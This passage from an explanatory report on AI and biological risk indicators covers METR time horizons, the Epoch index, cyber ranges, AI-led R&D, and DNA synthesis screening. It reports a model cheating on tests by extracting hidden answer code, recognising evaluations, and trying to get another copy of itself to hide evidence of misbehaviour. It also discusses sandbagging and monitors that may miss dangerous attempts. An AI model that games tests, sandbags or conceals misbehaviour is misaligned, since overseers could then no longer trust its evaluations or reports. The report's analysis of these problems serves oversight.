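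The shape of the fitted curve can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its performance improves. METR recalculated the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

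The choice of success rate also changes how fast progress appears. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose about 2.4-fold, from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only 1.4-fold, from about 49 to 70 minutes. The 50% horizon, or one at an even lower success rate, is more useful for judging the risk from a malicious user who can retry until an attempt works. The 80% horizon is more relevant to how much work a company could hand over to AI without checking it.

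Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calculates that models may have seen material related to almost two thirds of the tasks in HCAST, the largest of METR's three task sets, and that solutions to around a third of the tasks are in the training data. METR's comparison of public and private tasks partly answers this objection, since most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but a private task could still resemble material elsewhere on the internet. The article argues that the way METR timed people is an even bigger problem. METR acknowledges substantial uncertainty here, estimating that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4.

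The measure failed outright for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method scores such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5–40). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13–11,400) and leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

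The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 24-fold increase would take more than 13 months, so the choice of scoring rule changed the result by more than a year of progress would. METR treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That was reasonable, but it is a weak basis for a warning system, because anyone who interprets unclear results by assuming that the trend has continued will be slow to notice when it breaks.

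METR's chart lags behind newer models. When Metavert checked it in early October, its last logged update was 8 May 2026. METR takes at least one or two weeks to complete a full evaluation and does not evaluate every model.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these limits by combining many tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 of them. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. In a standard version, the expected score of a model on a test is

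score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is the same S-curve that METR uses, with one important change. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the pattern of models' scores. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results link the two tests to a common scale. A model's score on either then helps to place it.

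The explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the index's method works even when most models have taken only some of the tests. This matters because leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND. The index can continue after this happens, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests.

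The index also helps test whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit is two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The three measures are not fully independent, because they reflect the same models and training methods, but the ECI and the mathematics index do not depend on METR's human timings or its few long tasks.

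The disadvantage of the index is that its points have no meaning outside it. A manager or a minister can picture what an 8-hour horizon means, but cannot tell from a ten-point rise on the ECI which new tasks a model can do. An average over dozens of tests can also hide a jump in a single dangerous skill.

Developers can calculate their own versions of capability measures, but this adds a further risk of bias. Anthropic's internal version showed an unusually large jump for Claude Mythos Preview. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal tests, which would inflate the score. It adds that the jump may be temporary if it came from a one-off increase in model size.

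### Cyber tests and the number of attempts

Skill at ordinary programming is only loosely connected to catastrophe. Tests of hacking measure something closer to harm, because breaking into a network without the owner's permission is itself an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses two kinds of cyber measurement. Cyber task horizons measure time horizons on individual hacking exercises. Network ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps, such as finding a weak machine, stealing a password and moving deeper into the system. A model that can do each step may still fail to carry out the whole attack.

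A range result based on few attempts is imprecise. If a model takes over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, the observed rate is 30%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would run from 21% to 40%. Ten failures in ten attempts would not be reassuring either, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about one time in 18.

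An average success rate can also understate the threat. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once. On a real network, though, staff may notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out. A cyber range doesn't capture this unless someone plays the defenders. AI agents did break into real networks in 2026, but those break-ins belong with the evidence on incidents.

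### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems begin to do much of the work of improving AI, capabilities could rise faster than any past trend suggests. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI is accelerating AI research. (Language models drafted most of their report, under the direction of RAND researchers.) *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that is. It also notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A model may therefore have helped to build its successor before outsiders can test it.

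In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far on how much of its research and development AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

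These figures depend on Anthropic's judgements of its own product, drawn from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two weaknesses that the company acknowledges. There is no standard method, so another developer's 26% might mean something different, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. If a newer Claude applies a looser standard for what counts as leading, the index could rise without any change in the work.

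The share of work that Claude does is also not a measure of how much faster research goes. If the 26% reflects working time, Claude does all of it with no human effort, and the remaining 74% goes no faster than before, then research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. If supervising Claude takes a third of the time that its share of the work used to take, the speed-up is only about 1.2 times. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but the index does not measure how much time that saves.

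Direct evidence on speed is weak. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a METR survey of 349 technical workers, in which the median worker thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Todd concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress.

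METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its randomised trial, which compares tasks done with and without AI to measure the speed-up, no longer works. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks that they expected AI to speed up most, so the raw results probably understate the gain. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to interpret. Since self-reports may overstate the gain, there may be no reliable measure of it.

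Clymer and colleagues propose a more relevant threshold. They count most of a company's research and engineering as automated when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. No company will try either, so they suggest tracking how much code agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful staff find the agents.

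*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues for tracking the consequences of automation as well as its extent, particularly whether it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research and whether human oversight can keep pace. Anthropic's disclosure provides a little of this information. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Without comparable figures from earlier months or other companies, nobody can tell whether those shares are rising.

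Most of the relevant evidence stays inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on unpublished tests and internal monitoring in its discussion of automated research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic has since repeated its plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of employees.

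An index like this from every large developer would still be useful. Unless the ratings are very poor, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a change in rating habits. The rise also appeared before any company claimed to have fully automated research.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best by choosing a good scaffold, clear instructions and a large enough budget for reasoning. METR does this on a small practice set of tasks before it runs the main evaluation.

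The choice of scaffold alone can change a model's measured time horizon. When METR moved the same set of tasks from one testing system to another, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes. The drop in task scores was statistically significant for both models. If horizons double every 89 to 196 days, GPT-4o's drop equals two to four months of progress.

Testers who do a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities will understate the danger. A user with more time or a better scaffold may later get more out of the same model without retraining it. Tests therefore give stronger evidence that a dangerous ability is present than that it is absent. A developer that wants to release a model also has little incentive to search hard for its most dangerous abilities.

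Some models can detect from the wording or setting of a task that they are probably being tested. A model might then behave more cautiously than it would in real use, or deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). Better testing technique will not make the results accurate if the model changes its behaviour in these ways.

METR found substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how visible this was, since a company that catches clumsy deception would probably catch more serious forms too. It would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, outsiders can't tell whether a fall in observed misbehaviour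 reflects better behaviour or better concealment unless they know how the developer achieved it.

Testers check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested partly by reading its visible reasoning. That check becomes weaker as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures this ability on 37 sets of tasks that models have to answer without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the sets, and GPT-5.5 did so on 4. GPT-6 Astra's results were so close to the test's ceiling that the researchers added ten invented results for longer tasks to produce even a rough estimate of its time horizon.

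Outside testing is also less independent than it may appear. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but the public should not rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. METR's later *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence on internal incidents, safeguards and the acceleration of research.

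### What capability scores omit

A capability score indicates what could happen if someone used a model to do harm or if the model pursued harmful aims of its own, but not how likely either is. METR concentrates on measuring capability because it considers current models' limited abilities a more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control than their aims. It expects aims to matter more as abilities grow. If so, capability scores would become less informative about risk as they rise.

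Access to a model can change without affecting its test scores. The Decoder reported that the US government was blocking Claude Mythos 5 soon after its release. Such a block reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, while theft or public release of the model's parameters would increase that number.

Measurements of capability alone can suggest that danger is rising when it is falling, because better safeguards can outweigh a gain in capability. Suppose a model's success rate at a harmful task doubles from 20% to 40%, while the share of harmful requests that its safeguards stop rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that a harmful request succeeds then falls from 10% to 4%.

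Safeguards are no easier to measure. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action by its roughly 30,000 internal research and engineering agents, and that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. The rate could be that low because the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or because the monitor misses most of their dangerous attempts.

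## What do the price of synthetic DNA and the cost of screening orders reveal?

Synthetic DNA is already so cheap that a further fall in its price would do little to make an attack easier. The cost of screening orders is also a poor warning sign, because the same change in cost can accompany either better or worse protection. The share of orders that suppliers screen and the number of dangerous orders they stop would be more useful indicators. Outsiders have only rough estimates of the first and even less information about the second.

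### What a base of DNA costs

In 2002, poliovirus became the first infectious virus that researchers built from synthetic DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at more than $10 per base pair. A base pair is one rung of the DNA ladder. Suppliers also measure length in bases or nucleotides, which are equivalent for comparing prices.

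*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the cost of the poliovirus genome at $300,000 in 2002 and the cost of the same genetic material today at less than $1,000. The genome is about 7,500 bases long, so the price fell from about $40 a base to 13 cents or less, halving at least once every three years on average.

Between those dates, in 2017, Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct virus, with mail-order DNA for about $100,000, according to a WIRED story transcribed by Podchaser. The work took about six months. The genome is more than 200,000 bases long, so the DNA must have cost less than 50 cents a base even if it used up the whole budget.

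The price of synthetic DNA depends on whether customers buy short strands, buy assembled genes, or print it themselves on a benchtop machine. Short strands, or oligonucleotides, are usually the cheapest per base because the maker can skip assembly and much of the checking. Genes cost more because errors build up with length, so makers have to join shorter pieces and check the result. If each added base were correct 99.5% of the time, about 61% of 100-base strands would be free of errors, but fewer than 1% of 1,000-base strands would be. IFP puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210, which is 7 to 21 cents a base if the order is 1,000 bases long.

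Analysts can easily mix up the prices of genes and short strands. Baum and colleagues report that the price has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002. A thousandfold fall would bring $10 a base down to 1 cent and $40 down to 4 cents. Both are below the price of a typical gene today, so the reported fall probably reflects products cheaper than genes. A price series that starts with genes and ends with short strands would exaggerate how much gene prices have fallen.

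Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, have no single price per base. If a machine costs $50,000 and its chemicals cost 5 cents a base, a laboratory that prints a million bases over the machine's life pays 10 cents a base, while one that prints 100,000 pays 55 cents. The length of DNA that the machines can print and the number of machines in use are better indicators than the price. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a white paper by staff at the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, cited a projection that the machines would be able to print DNA as long as the smallest viral genomes by some point between 2026 and 2029. In June 2026, IFP described the number in use as small.

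### Why cheaper DNA now matters less

Besides DNA, an attacker would need the skill to turn it into a working virus, a suitable laboratory and a way to test the result. Suppose, for illustration, that these cost $200,000. At the 2002 price, $300,000 of DNA would have made up 60% of the total, so halving the price of DNA would have cut the total by 30%. At today's price, $1,000 of DNA makes up 0.5% of the total, so halving the price would cut the total by about 0.25%. The price of DNA was therefore a much better indicator in 2002 than it is now.

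The number of people with the necessary skill is a more direct indicator of the danger than the price of DNA, but it is harder to measure. Baum and colleagues say it has grown from dozens to many thousands since 2002. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an estimate of about 30,000 by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and one of Baum's co-authors. That estimate is one expert's judgement, and very few skilled people would want to start a pandemic. AI may also reduce the skill required, which the price of DNA would not reflect.

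Researchers also cannot calibrate the price against actual attacks. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, even though the price has fallen at least 300-fold. That record is consistent with a hazard rate that has stayed very low or one that has risen a great deal from a tiny base.

The price still matters indirectly, because it affects the volume of orders. Hovde and colleagues cite a forecast that the US market for DNA synthesis will grow from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $9.3 billion in 2034, or about 19% a year. If that forecast holds and the price per base keeps falling by about 21% a year, the rate the poliovirus figures imply, the number of bases sold will grow by about 50% a year. A supplier whose sales and expert reviews grew at that rate would need about 50% more reviewers each year, while its revenue grew by only about 19%.

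### How screening works and which steps cost money

To screen an order, a supplier uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks the customer, for example by looking at their institution and publications and whether they are on a sanctions list. If the software finds a match, a trained person works out whether the sequence is a real concern and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The supplier then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may alert the authorities.

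The software comparison costs very little. The prototype of SecureDNA, the free screening system that Baum and colleagues describe, cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion base pairs a year. At full capacity, screening a 1,000-base gene would cost less than a tenth of a cent. IFP considers sequence comparison so cheap that no supplier can credibly claim it can't afford it.

Checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A supplier can spread this cost over repeat orders, so even human review would add about $1.40 to each order from a laboratory that places ten a year.

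Reviewing matches is expensive because it takes expert time. In 2019, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS, a Californian public broadcaster, that a near match "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee". The average cost per order is

review cost per order = share of orders flagged × hours per match × hourly cost of the reviewer

If the software flags 5% of orders, and each flagged order takes an hour to review at $100 an hour, review adds $5 to the cost of the average order. A supplier can reduce that figure by making its software more accurate or by telling its reviewers to work faster.

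Much of this cost does not fall when DNA gets cheaper. Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, made this point from inside the industry, as employees of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. They described the cost of screening as relatively fixed, so that it takes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper. As a share of an order's price, it is

screening share = cost of the check / (price per base × number of bases)

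The table applies this to a 1,000-base order, using a hypothetical $5 check and the two customer-check costs IFP cites. It assumes the supplier runs a new check for every order.

| Price per base | Price of the order | $1.18 check | $5 check | $14.04 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 10 cents | $100 | 1.2% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 cent | $10 | 12% | 50% | 140% |

A supplier can easily absorb a screening cost of half of 1%, but at 50%, a competitor that skips screening has a large price advantage. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, complains that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. In his article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks Congress to make screening compulsory.

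Nearly all the DNA suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost of screening was the lack of a clear standard for what is "good enough." Suppliers did not know how much to invest, and scientists did not know which orders would raise questions or what paperwork would answer them.

### Why a change in cost can mean opposite things

The danger depends on how many harmful orders get through. Let c be the share of orders that suppliers screen and d the share of dangerous orders that screening stops when it takes place. If dangerous orders were spread across suppliers in the same way as ordinary ones, then

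share of dangerous orders that get through = 1 − c × d

In this formula, the cost of screening affects the danger only through coverage (c) and detection (d), and it can raise or lower them. The next table uses invented figures to show how.

| What happens | Cost per order | Coverage | Detection | Dangerous orders that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Better software, so more suppliers screen | $2.50 | 90% | 90% | 19% |
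| Suppliers cut back human review | $2.50 | 80% | 60% | 52% |
| Stricter checks | $10 | 80% | 95% | 24% |
| Stricter checks, so some suppliers stop screening | $10 | 60% | 95% | 43% |

Tracking the cost alone would not show whether the danger had gone up or down. The share that gets through can fall from 28% to 19% or rise to 52% when the cost halves, and it can fall to 24% or rise to 43% when the cost doubles.

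The AI-assisted customer check seems to save money without weakening screening, since the study found no loss of accuracy. IFP also proposes letting researchers prove their identity once and use the same credential with every supplier, which would cut costs without removing a check. But a supplier that sent fewer matches to its experts would report similar savings, and its accounts would not show whether they came from reduced review or better software.

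Screening can take up a larger share of a gene's price even when the cost of screening stays the same. If the price of a gene falls from $100 to $50 and the check still costs $5, the screening share doubles from 5% to 10%. Suppliers may then be more tempted to skip the check, but the danger rises only if some of them do. The screening share could therefore serve as an early sign of pressure on suppliers, as long as someone also measures the fraction of orders that are screened.

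### How much DNA do suppliers screen?

The most common estimate of screening coverage is about 80%. Baum and colleagues cited it in 2024 as the share of global DNA synthesis monitored voluntarily by members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members follow a common screening protocol. In January 2026, Hovde and colleagues cited experts who estimated that 20% of orders go unscreened, which implies the same 80%. Neither team counted the orders itself, so the later date does not make the estimate more current.

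Coverage looks far lower when measured by number of companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, but even if none do, both findings could be correct because a few companies dominate the market. If ten large companies sold 80% of the world's synthetic DNA and were the only ones to screen, coverage would be 80% by volume and about 1.4% by number of companies.

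IFP wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The existing estimate for the industry is similar, but it measures the share of volume rather than the share of companies, so it doesn't show how close the industry is to that target. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. About 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so rules in those three places would cover about 70% of these suppliers.

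IFP bases its target on a model of a person who tries to obtain dangerous DNA and may give up, succeed, or attract police attention. It finds that raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, while the benefit grows quickly above 50–60%. A simplified version shows why. Suppose screening detects 90% of dangerous orders, half of the people it catches are stopped for good, and the rest try again. About 90% of all those who try would eventually succeed at 20% coverage, 71% at 50%, and 44% at 80%. If nobody reported or investigated the attempts, everyone who kept trying would eventually succeed at any coverage below 100%, so reports to the authorities are worth measuring alongside coverage.

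The model depends on several numbers that nobody has observed, including how easily screening deters people. IFP calls 80% a target and does not consider that exact level special. The authors have a stake in the subject because they work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects.

IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen because it wants people with bad intentions to be unsure which ones do. This secrecy also makes screening coverage harder to measure, but governments could still publish total coverage by volume and by number of companies without naming them.

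Figures for mail-order DNA will cover a smaller share of all synthetic DNA as benchtop machines spread. Suppose suppliers screen 80% of the DNA they sell, but a fifth of all synthetic DNA is made on benchtop machines without any screening. Only 64% of all synthetic DNA would be screened, but a survey of suppliers would still show 80%.

### Detection, false alarms and the SecureDNA test

A supplier can screen every order and still miss dangerous ones. Outside tests have found weak screening even at some companies that claim to screen. Diggans and Leproust noted in 2019 that the US government's guidance set no required detection rate or limit on false alarms, which made it hard for companies to know when their systems were good enough. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that companies also drew up their own lists of dangerous sequences. Without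 a common list, companies' detection rates are hard to compare.

Detection can also get worse while the cost and coverage of screening stay the same. Most systems look for similarities to known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable as AI helps design sequences that resemble nothing in nature. A detection rate measured two years ago may therefore be too high for today's orders.

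SecureDNA provides unusually detailed figures on false alarms. It is designed to compare orders with a list of hazards without revealing the customer's designs or the list. Software at the supplier cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with the help of a secret key. Several servers each hold part of the key, so nobody can steal it by breaking into just one. A database then compares the scrambled pieces with hazards scrambled the same way, and approves, flags or denies the order. A typical check takes less time than loading a web page.

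Baum and colleagues ran the system on about 67 million base pairs of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The collection contained more than 150,000 genes and short strands, and about 6 million of the base pairs stored digital data and had no biological purpose. About 96% of the sequences matched nothing in the hazard database. The system flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. The team found that every denied gene came from a pathogen closely related to the hazard it matched, so none was a random false alarm. If the 150,000 sequences were independent, the true rate of random false alarms could still be as high as about 1 in 50,000.

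If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends an hour on each match, screening that flags 0.91% of orders would add an average of 91 cents per order, compared with $5 for a system that flags 5%. Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would be initially denied.

But the test did not measure how many dangerous orders SecureDNA would catch. A system that approved everything would also have produced no false alarms. Measuring detection would require sequences whose danger was already known. Several of the researchers also belong to the foundation that runs SecureDNA, so an independent test would be more convincing.

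Screening can also correctly flag a sequence ordered by a harmless customer. Suppose one order in a million comes from someone dangerous, and the system denies 0.41% of orders, including that one. Out of a million orders, it would deny 4,100, and 4,099 of those would come from people with legitimate reasons. A rise in denials could therefore mean that more laboratories were studying a particular virus, so it would be weak evidence that more people were trying to cause harm.

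The time staff spend on each match would show whether reviewers are keeping up. If matches doubled and the review team stayed the same size, the average time per match would have to halve or a backlog would build up. Review time should still be interpreted alongside a detection rate, because better software can also shorten reviews by giving experts clearer information.

These measures cover only part of the biological danger. According to *Gene Synthesis Security*, screening is likely to work best against accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers, and is unlikely to stop a capable state or organisation that can make its own DNA. Even if screening covered every order and detected every dangerous one, the hazard rate from these capable actors would barely change.

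### Screening rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

For most of the past two decades, screening was voluntary. The US Department of Health and Human Services published guidance in 2010 that asked suppliers to screen DNA of 200 nucleotides or more. In 2024, a White House framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. It was to apply first to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, then to those of at least 50 from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the White House framework within 90 days.

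The replacement was released on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

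It also changes what the government can measure. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers simply declared that they screened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and verify the screening software. Federal authorities will receive reports of flagged orders in a standard form. If NIST published totals, outsiders could track the number of certified suppliers, the share of orders flagged and the time taken to resolve them. But NIST's work depends on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, doubts that the money will arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in the journal *Science*.

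New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines but doesn't require them to. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding remain outside the policy. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that they carry out about 25% of US research on human pathogens. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen all orders and customers, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. NTI wants Congress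 to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

US rules can still affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide this way. The new policy will probably raise costs for certified suppliers, since they have to verify customers and keep records. If enough foreign companies get certified to keep American customers, both costs and screening coverage will rise. Any companies that serve only buyers outside the policy will have a price advantage because they can skip the checks.

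The EU and the UK were still working towards compulsory screening when IFP reviewed their plans in June 2026. The EU's Biotech Act mostly reduces regulation, but screening is one of its main security provisions. The British government's 2025 biological security strategy made compulsory screening a priority.

A British cost-benefit analysis cited by both IFP and Hovde and colleagues estimates that every £1 spent on compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, mostly by making pandemics less likely. IFP puts the net gain at £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million a year. Screening would still break even if the true benefit were 29% of the estimate. But the benefit depends on how much screening reduces the yearly chance of a pandemic, which nobody has measured, so the analysts had to assume a figure.

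## Do biology test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

Using cheap DNA takes laboratory skill, and AI could make up for some of the skill a person lacks. To judge how much, AI developers have relied heavily on written tests, on which the best models now outscore virologists. But in the one large laboratory trial so far, beginners who used mid-2025 models completed the main tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet. The models' high test scores therefore did not lead to more success in the laboratory, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models.

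### What the written tests measure

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the nonprofit SecureBio. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which concern practical problems such as why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the total as 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers one AI model's test results, gives 279, of which 172 require images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse and not the ability to carry out an attack.

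Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time. SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up but not consult AI or colleagues. Their low average partly reflects the strict marking and the time limit.

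In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) why this mattered. As long as models scored below experts, a developer could cite the result as evidence that its model added little danger. But a model that scores above them might be very useful to an attacker or hardly useful at all, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

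Scores also depend on which questions a developer uses. The Beam results cover only the VCT's text questions, 107 of the test's 279, so they are not comparable with scores on the full test.

Newer tests require models to carry out work as well as answer questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents complete biology tasks that also need software skills, and leading models match or exceed experts. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. But models do much worse when they have to decide which experiments to run. On *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which simulates real laboratories, the strongest model averages less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

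### What novices can do at a computer

A model's own score does not show how much it helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured that help with 57 novices and eight sets of written and computer tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

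AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times its original level. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63–6.87).

| Who took the VCT | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22% |
| Novices with 2025 AI models | 28% |
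| Latest models alone, as of May 2026 | 55–61% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But on most tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI. In molecular biology, for example, the model scored 49%, while the novices scored 25%. Novices missed out on much of the model's ability because they asked it poor questions or rejected correct answers.

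On one long virology exercise, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Both groups had received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, because AI would otherwise have helped novices find the right source. The result is also hard to interpret because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

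In earlier studies, people planned attacks on paper, and AI helped them less. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

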